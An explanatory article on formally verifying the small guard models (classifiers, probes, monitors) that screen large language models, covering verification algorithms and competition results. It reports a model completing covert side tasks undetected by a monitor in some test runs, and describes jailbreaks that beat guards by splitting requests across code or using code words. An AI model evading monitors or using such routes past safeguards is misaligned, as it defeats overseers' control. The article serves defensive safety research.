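# Formally verifying the small models that guard large ones

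## What guard models are, and the argument for verifying them

A guard model is a learned component that screens, watches or scores a larger AI model. Companies train large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as Claude and Gemini, to refuse dangerous requests. This training is unreliable, and people keep finding prompts, known as jailbreaks, that get around it, so the companies add guards. One guard might block a prompt asking for help with a nerve agent, and another might flag an AI agent tampering with its own permissions.

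Formal verification means proving by computer that a system meets a stated requirement on every input in a stated set. Engineers have long applied it to chips and safety-critical software, and since the late 2010s researchers have applied it to neural networks. Frontier language models are far too large to verify this way, but some of their guards are millions of times smaller, and a computer may be able to prove something about them.

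### Four kinds of guard

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the network computes a vector of several thousand numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next layer. Guards attach to this process at different points.

A safety classifier reads the prompt before the large model does, or reads the model's response, and outputs a score for how likely the text is to be harmful. The operator picks a threshold, and the system blocks any text that scores above it.

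A probe runs inside the large model and computes the same kind of score from the model's activations. The model produces these activations anyway, so the only extra computation is the probe's own.

A monitor tracks what a model does, such as the commands an agent runs or the reasoning it writes down, usually over a longer stretch. It typically outputs a suspicion score, or a flag that halts the agent or sends the transcript to a person. Some monitors run live, and others process the logs afterwards.

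A reward model is used during training, before the large model is released. It reads a prompt and a candidate response and outputs a single number, and the training algorithm adjusts the large model so that its responses score higher. Users never interact with the reward model, but its mistakes can persist in the large model's behaviour.

These names describe what a guard model does more than how it is built. A probe can serve as a monitor, and companies often combine a probe with a text classifier.

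### Sizes

The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight, sums the results and adds one more learned number, the bias:

score(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

A simple probe on one layer of 4,096 activations has 4,097 parameters (learned numbers). A probe can also read many layers at once. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a probe that reads 46 layers of 4,096 activations each and has about 188,000 weights. Running it takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for a separate text classifier with 4 billion parameters.

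Text classifiers are much larger. The smaller version of BERT, a 2018 language model that many classifiers are built on, has 110 million parameters. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) trained guards based on models ranging from BERT to Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. The Llama classifier is about two million times the size of the single-layer linear probe.

Monitors can also be large general-purpose models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 names Claude Opus 4.8 as the monitor in the company's main offline pipeline. Even a monitor this large still makes mistakes. In LinuxArena, a test of covert side tasks, Mythos 5.1 succeeded without detection by an Opus 4.8 monitor 22% of the time with its extended thinking off and 13.9% with it on.

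A guard's size also depends on which parts are counted. A text classifier has a backbone, the large network that turns text into a vector, and a head, the small final part that turns the vector into a score. The head of an 8-billion-parameter classifier may be a linear function with 4,097 parameters, just like a probe. A probe also has a backbone, the part of the guarded model that produces its activations. The probe is tiny if this backbone is left out, but including the backbone adds much of the guarded model to its size.

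### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. Their selected design is not linear. It takes each token's activations from the layer halfway through Gemini and passes them through a small network of two layers, each 100 units wide. The units are ReLUs, which output zero for any negative input and leave positive inputs alone. Ten "attention heads" then give every token a value v and an importance weight α. For each window of ten consecutive tokens ending at position t, a head computes the weighted average

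v̄(t) = Σ αⱼvⱼ / Σ αⱼ

and the score comes from the highest average anywhere in the prompt. If Gemini's activation vectors had 4,096 entries, the whole probe would have about 420,000 weights.

The windows are there because of long prompts. Gemini accepts about a million tokens, and an attacker can bury one harmful request in a mass of innocent code. A probe that averages over the entire prompt dilutes the signal until it vanishes. One could train on long prompts instead, but that raised the training cost 22-fold, so Kramár and colleagues trained the selected probe on 3,175 mostly short examples and relied on the architecture to carry over. Their measurements compare it with a linear probe that averages over all tokens, and with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to act as a classifier:

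| Test | Selected probe | Averaging linear probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, ordinary short prompts | 0.7% | 1.05% | 0.3% |
| False alarms, benign security questions | 6.71% | 11.41% | 14.09% |
| False alarms, ordinary long prompts | 1.23% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| Misses, short attacks | 8.58% | 13.69% | 8.58% |
| Misses, attacks in long prompts | 3.03% | 99.13% | 6.06% |
| Misses, attacks spread over several turns | 26.25% | 63.32% | 13.51% |
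| Misses, known jailbreaks | 2.41% | 70.48% | 8.74% |
| Misses, attacks an AI rewrote as stories | 42.46% | 47.56% | 20.65% |
| Weighted error | 2.64% | 6.18% | 2.04% |

The score in the last row weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, on the grounds that real attacks are rare. A guard can therefore score 2.64% and still miss two in five of the rewritten attacks.

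On that weighted measure, the probe comes close to Gemini 2.5 Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. A system that combines the two does better than either alone. It uses the probe's verdict when the score is very high or very low and sends the rest, about 8% of prompts, to the language model. The error bars are wide. Google has put probes informed by this work into the public versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do little against adaptive attacks, in which the attacker studies the defence and adjusts.

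### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers guard against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They are named after the "constitution", a set of written rules about what is allowed, which the company uses to generate synthetic training data. The first version, in 2025, had one classifier for prompts and another for responses. Attackers beat it by splitting a request across the functions of a computer program and having Claude reassemble it. They also had Claude answer in code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemical reagents, so that the response looked innocent on its own.

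The obvious repair is an exchange classifier, which reads the response together with the prompt. It worked better but cost 50% more to run. Cunningham and colleagues cut the cost by putting a cheaper filter in front, and in the final design that filter is a linear probe on the activations of every layer of Claude Sonnet 4.5. A moving average smooths the probe's scores, so that one odd token cannot set it off. When the smoothed score passes a threshold, which happens for about 5.5% of traffic, the exchange goes on to a text classifier that Anthropic fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. The verdict then rests on a weighted sum of the two raw scores:

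final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

The probe and the text classifier both contribute because they tend to make different mistakes. On about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, their scores were less correlated than the scores of two text classifiers.

Anthropic measured robustness by paying people to try to make each system answer eight forbidden questions. A "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that gets answers to more than five of them, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

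| System | Relative compute cost | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Refusals in production traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100% | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two text classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe plus classifier | 3.5% | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The reduction in extra compute is solid and large. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, a summary for general readers, reports that the final system adds roughly 1% compute, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 version. It also reports an 87% drop in refusals, from the 0.38% published in 2025 to 0.05%. The drop is about a third when the final system is compared with Cunningham and colleagues' rebuilt version of the older design, and both intermediate systems refused less often than the final one.

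The robustness figure is uncertain because it rests on a single high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts over some 1,700 hours. If the attempts are independent, a 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate is about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand attempts, which includes the old system's rate. The final system may well be the most robust of the four, but one vulnerability is too little data to show that.

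Anthropic has since built on the same design for cybersecurity. In Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, a probe screens all traffic and passes anything related to cyberattacks to a trained language-model classifier, which decides jointly with the probe. On most interfaces, the older Opus 4.8 then answers the requests that the guards flag. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the safeguards against cyber and biological misuse allow the company to offer Fable to everyone, while Mythos goes only to organisations that apply for access.

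Strict guards also get in the way of legitimate work. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic had cut that model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring dual-use work in fields such as virology. Requiring a guard to catch everything harmful is therefore not enough, because operators also want it to allow legitimate work.

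### What a proof adds to a test

Every figure above comes from testing, and a test covers only the inputs that somebody tried. Kezins and colleagues argue the same about red-teaming. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a new classifier blocks one jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases, but that figure doesn't cover other techniques. In 569,000 attempts against the two-classifier sequence in the table above, paid attackers found no jailbreak that worked on all eight questions. But experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the sequence, using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

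Verification starts from a different sort of question. Write f for the guard as a mathematical function, X for a set of inputs and ψ for a condition on the output. The query is then:

for every x in X, does ψ hold of f(x)?

The set X is the region, and X and ψ together form the specification. A verifier, the program that answers the query, looks for a counterexample, meaning some x in X for which ψ fails. It has two definite answers. SAT, short for "satisfiable", means that a counterexample exists. UNSAT, the desired result, means that none exists, so the property holds on the whole region.

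A toy probe takes two activations, x₁ and x₂, and flags an input when the score 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5 is above zero. The specification is that it flags every point where both activations lie between 0 and 1. The answer is SAT, because the score is −0.5 at x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1. If we shrink the region so that x₁ is at least 0.5, the lowest possible score is 0.5 and the answer becomes UNSAT. The proof covers all of the infinitely many points in the region without trying them one by one.

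A proof of this kind is called a certificate. Some methods give a weaker, probabilistic certificate, which bounds how often the property fails under an assumed distribution of inputs, or holds only with a stated confidence.

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if, given enough time, it always reaches a definite answer. Soundness is essential but easy to achieve on its own, since a program that returns "unknown" for everything is sound. The difficulty is getting definite answers for networks of a useful size before time or memory runs out.

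Proofs can miss attacks too, because each one covers only the region it specifies. In the toy example, a certificate for the smaller box guarantees nothing about a point just outside it, and an attacker can use that point. The certificate also doesn't show that the box was the right one to check.

### The argument in four premises

The case for this whole line of work is that verifying the guard makes the guarded system safer. That conclusion needs four premises.

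1. Guards are small enough to verify. This means that a sound verifier can settle real specifications, at a cost somebody would pay, for guards like the ones companies deploy. The number of weights matters here, and so do the operations the guard performs and the size of the region. It also matters whether f is only the head, or the whole path from the text to the score.

2. A property worth having can be stated precisely. "Block requests for help with weapons" is not yet a specification. Someone has to supply an X that takes in the harmful requests without sweeping in the chemistry homework, and a ψ that says what the guard must do with them.

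3. What someone proves of the mathematical model holds of the deployed one. The function f on paper usually works with exact numbers, whereas the guard in a data centre rounds them, runs on particular chips and depends on the software around it. Cunningham and colleagues found during their red-teaming that bugs in that surrounding software could work as jailbreaks, and they note that even a perfect classifier would not help in such a case.

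4. A proved property of the guard limits the harm the whole system can do. The system includes the large model, any other guards and users who can try again, so a certificate for one component has to connect to what finally reaches the user. In Constitutional Classifiers++, for example, a proof that the probe's score passes its threshold on every activation in some region would show that the system escalates those exchanges. It would not show that the system blocks them, because the text classifier supplies 45% of the final weighting and can outvote the probe.

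## How exact verification and bound propagation work

A verifier can check a linear probe over a box of activations with one line of arithmetic. Each activation affects the score separately, so the lowest score comes from setting every activation to the end of its range that lowers the score. ReLU units make this harder because each one can be off (outputting zero) or on (copying its input). The network is linear once every unit's setting is fixed, but different inputs produce different settings. An exact verifier, meaning one that is both sound and complete, has to account for every combination of settings that inputs in the box can produce.

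The main methods all work on a toy guard with three ReLUs. It reads two activations, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₃ = ReLU(x₁ + 1)

f = h₁ + h₂ − h₃ + 1.5

The guard flags an input when its score f is above zero, and the specification is that it flags every input in the box. Working through the cases by hand shows that the guard meets this specification, because f equals 0.5 plus the larger of |x₁| and |x₂|. Over the box, f therefore ranges from 0.5, at the origin, to 1.5. A verifier starts with only the weights and has to prove that the minimum is positive.

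### Interval propagation

The cheapest method carries a range forward for every value in the network. Here x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ both lie between −2 and 2, and x₁ + 1 lies between 0 and 2. After the ReLUs, h₁, h₂ and h₃ each lie between 0 and 2. The lowest conceivable score takes the bottom of the range for the terms that f adds and the top for the term it subtracts:

f ≥ 0 + 0 − 2 + 1.5 = −0.5

For a whole layer with weights W and bias b, and inputs between l and u, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, write the same rule as

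lower limit = W⁺l + W⁻u + b

where W⁺ keeps only the positive weights and W⁻ only the negative ones.

The bound of −0.5 is correct but doesn't settle whether f can reach zero. h₃ equals 2 only when x₁ = 1, and then h₁ + h₂ is also 2. Interval propagation misses this because it doesn't track that all three units depend on the same x₁. The resulting loss of precision compounds with depth. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin used intervals for some of the intermediate limits in digit classifiers, the lower bound on an output moved by up to 5.64 in a four-layer network and by up to 792 in a six-layer one.

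Even so, the ranges are useful for sorting the neurons. The input to h₃ never drops below zero, so h₃ is always on and equals x₁ + 1 throughout the box. Such a neuron is stable. The inputs to h₁ and h₂ can have either sign, so those neurons are unstable. Replacing h₃ by x₁ + 1 leaves a simpler problem with two unknown settings:

f = h₁ + h₂ − x₁ + 0.5

### Searching over the on/off settings

One exact approach turns the question into a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Write a for x₁ + x₂ and add a switch z that must be 0 or 1. Four constraints then describe h₁ completely:

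h₁ ≥ 0

h₁ ≥ a

h₁ ≤ 2z

h₁ ≤ a + 2(1 − z)

If z = 1, the second and fourth constraints force h₁ = a, and the first then requires a ≥ 0, so the unit is on. If z = 0, the first and third force h₁ = 0, and the second requires a ≤ 0, so the unit is off. The 2s are the limits from interval propagation. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) points out that suitable limits are only guaranteed to exist if the specification bounds every input. The other unstable unit, h₂, needs its own switch, and h₃ needs none. A general-purpose MILP solver can then minimise f over both switches, and returns exactly 0.5.

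Solvers for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which combine logical case analysis with arithmetic, instead look for a counterexample, a point in the box where f ≤ 0. The obvious encoding makes each ReLU an either/or choice, so with n ReLUs the solver may have to try 2ⁿ combinations. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) found in *Reluplex* that this approach was practical only for very small networks.

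Their own solver, Reluplex, delays the choices for as long as it can. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, and treats a ReLU's input and output as two variables that may temporarily be inconsistent. On the toy guard it might begin at x₁ = 0.5, x₂ = 0 and h₁ = h₂ = 0. The score there is 0 and every linear constraint holds, but x₁ + x₂ = 0.5, so h₁ should be 0.5. Raising h₁ pushes the score above zero. Moving x₂ to −0.5 makes h₁ correct, but then x₁ − x₂ = 1, so h₂ should be 1 rather than 0. Once Reluplex has tried to repair the same ReLU five times, it splits that ReLU into an "on" case and an "off" case.

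Suppose it splits h₁:

- On. Now h₁ = x₁ + x₂, so f = x₂ + h₂ + 0.5. For f to be zero or less, x₂ must be at most −0.5. Since x₁ + x₂ is not negative, x₁ must be at least 0.5. That makes x₁ − x₂ at least 1, so h₂ must be on too. The score is then x₁ + 0.5, which is at least 1, a contradiction.
- Off. Now h₁ = 0, so f = h₂ − x₁ + 0.5. For f to be zero or less, x₁ must be at least 0.5, and since x₁ + x₂ is not positive, x₂ must be at most −0.5. Again h₂ must be on. The score is then −x₂ + 0.5, which is at least 1, another contradiction.

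Both cases fail, so the answer is UNSAT and the specification holds. Two unstable neurons could have meant four cases, but the tightened ranges settled h₂ without a split. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about 10% of the ReLUs in real networks settled the rest. Reluplex also traces each contradiction back to the split that caused it. If it has made eight nested splits and the contradiction follows from the fifth, it undoes the sixth, seventh and eighth together.

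Later solvers search the same settings in other ways. Vorobyov and Ilyushin describe how Marabou 2.0, Reluplex's successor, adds up each ReLU's error and reduces the total by continuous optimisation. At the starting point above, h₁ and h₂ are each off by 0.5, so the total is 1. Another solver, NeuralSAT, records impossible combinations of settings so it can skip every later case that contains one.

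### ACAS Xu

Reluplex became known through its use on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system originally looked up its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes. Engineers exploring a replacement compressed the table into 45 small neural networks that together take up less than three megabytes. Each network takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, the angle to it, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network has six hidden layers with 300 ReLUs in total, and it scores five possible advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong left or right turn. Earlier certification work had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters.

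Katz and colleagues checked ten properties of these networks. Five of them give an idea of the range:

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time | Case splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never "clear of conflict" with an intruder directly ahead | 42 | Proved for all | 8 hours | 52,080 |
| Score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold if the intruder is distant and much slower | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out on 4 | 110 hours for the proofs | 1,522,384 |
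| "Strong right" if the intruder is near and approaching from the left | 1 | Proved | 5 hours | 58,914 |
| No strong turn if vertical separation is large | 1 | Timed out | – | – |
| "Clear of conflict" or "weak left" if vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left" | 1 | Refuted | 11 hours | 116,697 |

The refutation confirmed a disagreement between the network and the original table that had also appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

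General-purpose solvers did much worse than Reluplex. Reluplex solved all eight simple queries within the four-hour limit, while the commercial optimiser Gurobi solved three and none of the four SMT solvers solved more than two. Gurobi was quick on the queries it could solve without splitting into cases and timed out on the rest.

Verification time depended heavily on the size of the region. For one input point, proving that the advice stayed the same when every input moved by up to 0.1 took about four hours. With a limit of 0.01, the proof took six seconds on the same network.

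### Why the problem is hard in theory

Three hundred ReLUs have 2³⁰⁰ on/off settings, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, which places it among the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. No known algorithm is fast on every instance of an NP-complete problem, and finding one would give a fast method for all of them, including many unrelated to neural networks.

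The proof turns logic puzzles into neural networks. A puzzle of the type called 3-SAT consists of clauses such as "p or q or not r", and the question is whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false, so that "not r" becomes 1 − r. The example clause becomes

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − (1 − r))

If p and q are 0 and r is 1, the clause is false, the ReLU outputs 1 and y is 0. For every other choice, the ReLU outputs 0 and y is 1. The network adds the y values of all m clauses. The total can reach m only if the puzzle has a solution, so a verifier that decides whether the network can output m also solves the puzzle.

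One loophole remains. The network's inputs are real numbers, so a verifier might "solve" the puzzle by setting p to 0.5. The original proof added a small sub-network to prevent this, but Sälzer and Lange found that it lets through every value from 0 to 1. Their replacement closes the gap:

ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½

This is zero only when x is exactly 0 or exactly 1.

They also repaired the other half of the proof, which has to show that solutions are easy to check. Their argument shows that the difficulty lies in finding the on/off setting of every ReLU. Once those settings are known, only a linear program remains, which computers can solve efficiently. If the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit, the problem can therefore be solved in polynomial time, however many inputs or weights the network has. Without that limit, the problem is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one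 output.

NP-hardness describes the worst case as networks grow, so it doesn't rule out verifying a particular guard. The proof uses networks whose weights encode logic puzzles, and a trained network can be far easier to verify over a modest region. For the property about an intruder directly ahead, Reluplex needed about 1,240 splits per network, nested 22 deep on average, on networks with 300 ReLUs. But it timed out on another property of a network with the same architecture. For now, the only reliable way to find out how hard a specification is to verify is to run a verifier on it.

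### Linear bounds

Exact search took hours for 300 neurons, so larger networks needed faster methods, even if those methods gave up completeness. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced one called CROWN, which could bound a network of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on a single processor core. Like interval propagation, CROWN is a form of bound propagation, but it keeps linear formulas in the inputs instead of only numbers, which preserves the fact that several neurons depend on the same input x₁.

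Stable ReLUs need no approximation. For an unstable ReLU whose input a lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, CROWN traps the output between two lines:

αa ≤ ReLU(a) ≤ u(a − l) / (u − l)

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. In the toy guard, l = −2 and u = 2, so the upper line is a/2 + 1. The MILP constraints give the same line if z may take fractional values, since adding the two constraints that contain z gives 2h₁ ≤ a + 2. The lower line passes through the origin, and its slope α can be anything from 0 to 1.

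CROWN then works backwards from the score. It replaces a neuron by its lower line where the score adds the neuron and by its upper line where the score subtracts it. The toy score adds both h₁ and h₂, so

f ≥ α₁(x₁ + x₂) + α₂(x₁ − x₂) − x₁ + 0.5

Collecting the terms gives

f ≥ (α₁ + α₂ − 1)x₁ + (α₁ − α₂)x₂ + 0.5

The right-hand side is linear, so its minimum over the box has a simple formula:

f ≥ 0.5 − |α₁ + α₂ − 1| − |α₁ − α₂|

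The bound is −0.5 whether both slopes are 0 or both are 1. Because these slopes are poorly chosen, the extra work does not improve on interval propagation.

A deeper network needs more passes. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) describes the usual order, in which interval propagation first identifies the unstable neurons. Backward passes then narrow the limits l and u on those neurons' inputs, and a last pass runs back from the output. Narrower limits make some neurons stable and bring the two lines closer together for the rest.

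### Choosing better slopes

No rule based on a single neuron can determine the right slope. According to *Fastened CROWN* (2019), every slope from 0 to 1 gives an equally tight lower line for an unstable ReLU, and tighter lines inside the network sometimes produce looser bounds on its output. In the toy guard, slopes of 0 remove h₁ and h₂ from the bound near x₁ = 1, where they offset the −x₁ in the score. Slopes of 1 cause the opposite problem near x₁ = −1, where the lines fall far below zero even though the units' outputs can't be negative.

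The answer is to pick the slopes by their effect on the final bound. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, treated them as adjustable parameters and improved them by gradient steps, much as one trains a network. This method is now called α-CROWN. For the toy guard, it solves

maximise 0.5 − |α₁ + α₂ − 1| − |α₁ − α₂|, with α₁ and α₂ between 0 and 1

With both slopes at 0, the lower bound is −0.5. Raising both slopes to 0.25 lifts the bound to 0, and raising them to 0.5 lifts it to 0.5. The x₁ and x₂ terms then cancel, leaving only the constant, so f is at least 0.5 everywhere in the box. This proves the specification, and the bound equals the true minimum.

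The verifier can stop optimising the slopes as soon as the bound is positive, even if better slopes exist. Any slopes between 0 and 1 give a sound bound (ignoring rounding errors), and in the toy guard any shared slope strictly between 0.25 and 0.75 would have made the bound positive.

If the limits l and u stay fixed, the best slopes give the same bound as a linear program built from the same relaxation. In a deep network, α-CROWN can give a tighter bound than that linear program because it can also adjust the early-layer slopes that determine the limits in later layers. A linear program can't treat those limits as variables, since the problem would no longer be linear.

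Optimised slopes still leave some true properties unproved. Suppose the specification also requires f to stay below 2, which it does, since its maximum is 1.5. The upper lines for h₁ and h₂ give

f ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 − x₁ + 0.5 = 2.5

The upper lines have no adjustable slope, so α-CROWN has nothing left to improve and the answer is "unknown".

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound combines the two approaches. The verifier first tries a bound that is quick to compute on the whole region. If that fails, it splits an unstable neuron into an on case and an off case, bounds each one, and keeps splitting whatever it can't prove. It stops when it has proved every case or found a counterexample. A scoring rule picks the next neuron to split by estimating how much each choice would tighten the bound.

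For the upper limit of 2, splitting h₁ alone leaves the bound stuck at 2.5. Splitting h₂ as well makes the guard linear in each case:

| Case | Condition | Score | Highest over the whole box | Lowest over the whole box | Lowest within the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both on | x₁ ≥ \|x₂\| | x₁ + 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| h₁ on, h₂ off | x₂ ≥ \|x₁\| | x₂ + 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| h₁ off, h₂ on | −x₂ ≥ \|x₁\| | −x₂ + 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
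| Both off | −x₁ ≥ \|x₂\| | −x₁ + 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

No case exceeds 1.5, so the score always stays below 2.

A verifier can also split the region itself into smaller boxes. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes this approach, in which the bounds tighten as the boxes shrink. Cutting the toy box at x₁ = 0 lets plain CROWN prove the original property, because slopes of 1 give f ≥ x₁ + 0.5 on the right half and slopes of 0 give f ≥ −x₁ + 0.5 on the left half. Splitting the region can work well for a system with five inputs, such as ACAS Xu. But the computation grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and halving the range of each of a probe's 4,096 activations once would produce 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ boxes, so splitting neurons is usually the better option for guards that read activations.

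The last two columns of the table show a flaw in branch and bound with CROWN or α-CROWN. When both units are on, the score is x₁ + 0.5 and x₁ can't be negative, so the true minimum is 0.5. But ordinary bound propagation sets h₁ and h₂ to "on" and then minimises over the entire box, including points such as x₁ = −1 that don't belong to the case. It gets −0.5 in all four cases, with no neurons left to split. Xu and colleagues proved that branch and bound with these bounds is incomplete for this reason. They restored completeness by calling a linear-programming solver when the fast method got stuck, but this was slow.

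### Handling thousands of cases at once

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, found a way to put each case's conditions into the bound itself. When both units are on, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ are zero or more. Subtracting a positive multiple of either can only lower the score, so for any β₁ and β₂ that are zero or more,

f ≥ x₁ + 0.5 − β₁(x₁ + x₂) − β₂(x₁ − x₂)

Minimising over the whole box now gives

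f ≥ 0.5 − |1 − β₁ − β₂| − |β₁ − β₂|

This equals the old bound of −0.5 when both multipliers are 0, and the true minimum of 0.5 when both are 0.5. The other three cases work the same way with some signs changed. As with the slopes, every allowed value gives a sound bound, and the verifier uses gradient steps to search for values that give tight bounds.

The multipliers also let the verifier rule out impossible cases. Suppose the region keeps x₁ between 0.5 and 1. Either ReLU can be off on its own, but they can't both be off, since that would require x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ to be zero or less, and their sum is 2x₁, which is at least 1. Plain CROWN doesn't detect this and still gives a bound of −0.5 for the impossible case. If both multipliers equal β, and β is at least 0.5, the new bound for that case is β. Raising β increases the bound without limit, so the verifier can discard the case. With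 these multipliers, branch and bound is complete again without a linear-programming solver.

The calculation also consists mostly of matrix multiplications, which graphics processors (GPUs) can run for many subregions at once. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* puts the number at tens of thousands. Wang and colleagues measured the benefit on 100 robustness queries for a small image classifier. An older branch-and-bound verifier that used linear programming took 39 minutes per query on average, examined about 1,000 branches and timed out on 36% of the queries. β-CROWN with a better splitting rule examined about 208,000 branches, but it processed them thousands of times faster, so it took only two minutes and timed out on 3%.

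Branching also proves much more than a single bound does. For a digit classifier with five hidden layers of 100 units, plain CROWN proved robustness on 16% of 1,000 test images, in less than a second per image. β-CROWN with branch and bound proved it on 69.9%, at 102 seconds per image. Attacks showed that at most 84.2% of the images could be robust, so about one in seven was still undecided for a network with 500 ReLUs.

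α,β-CROWN, the leading verifier in 2026, combines nearly all the methods described here. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winning version combines optimised slopes and β multipliers with branch and bound. It also uses cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that tighten the bounds further. For smaller networks it can use the MILP encoding, with α-CROWN supplying the limits on each neuron. In the toy guard, those limits were the 2s in the constraints for h₁. In a deep network, interval propagation might make them hundreds of times too large, which would make the solver's relaxation almost useless. Exact methods are still used for small networks, which may include many guards, but they rely on fast approximate bounds to make the search manageable.

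## What sizes and shapes of network can be verified

The best evidence of what these methods can verify comes from VNN-COMP, an annual competition in which research groups run their verifiers on the same networks and specifications. Most of the networks steer aircraft, classify images or help to run databases, but they vary widely in size and shape, so the results show which features make proofs hard.

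### The 2026 competition

The main track of the 2026 competition had 24 benchmarks, with 3,373 queries on 467 networks. Each benchmark is a set of related queries, and each query consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. Ladner and colleagues, who ran the competition, tested 13 verifiers on rented cloud machines of equal cost. α,β-CROWN used a machine with one GPU and 24 gigabytes of memory on it. Time limits averaged 141 seconds per query and ranged from 20 seconds for some small text classifiers to about 20 minutes for a large image network.

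A verifier earned 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, earned nothing for a timeout, and lost 150 points for a wrong answer. The organisers then rescaled the points so that the best verifier on each benchmark scored 100, which gave a benchmark with 18 queries the same weight as one with 1,080.

α,β-CROWN won with 2,344 points out of a possible 2,400. It settled 3,164 queries, or 93.8%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It got one query wrong and left 208 undecided. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

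The 93.8% figure describes this collection of problems and doesn't predict the success rate on a new network. Nearly a third of the queries come from safeNLP, a benchmark of small sentence classifiers, and α,β-CROWN settled every query in it. Without safeNLP, the figure is 90.9%. Other benchmarks are harder than a random sample would be, because their designers removed the queries that plain CROWN could already prove.

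The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on ten of the benchmarks. The time limits are averages where they vary within a benchmark.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Time limit | Settled in 2026 | Of which proofs | Settled in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone stability | 275 | 6 | 27 s | 80 of 80 | 68 | 80 of 80 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 186 of 186 | 139 | 186 of 186 |
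| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 10 min | 32 of 32 | 20 | 32 of 32 |
| Database and video-streaming systems | 33,000–37 million | 1–308 | 111 s | 194 of 194 | 194 | 194 of 194 |
| Malware classifiers | 102,000–1.5 million | about 4,000 | 100 s | 150 of 150 | 121 | 150 of 150 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 20 min | 18 of 18 | 18 | 18 of 18 |
| Seven-layer image classifiers | 575,000–1.1 million | 784–3,072 | 30 s | 152 of 180 | 25 | 153 of 180 |
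| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 160 of 200 | 127 | 129 of 200 |
| Tiny ImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 177 of 200 | 139 | 175 of 200 |
| Binary traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 8 min | 36 of 45 | 0 | 43 of 45 |

The 2025 figures come from *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The comparison with 2026 is rough because the queries changed between the two years. For example, α,β-CROWN settled all 150 malware-classifier queries both times, but proved 131 in 2025 and 121 in 2026. The rise on CIFAR-100, from 129 to 160, is probably too large to come from the choice of images alone. On most of the other unsolved benchmarks, the leading tool's count barely changed.

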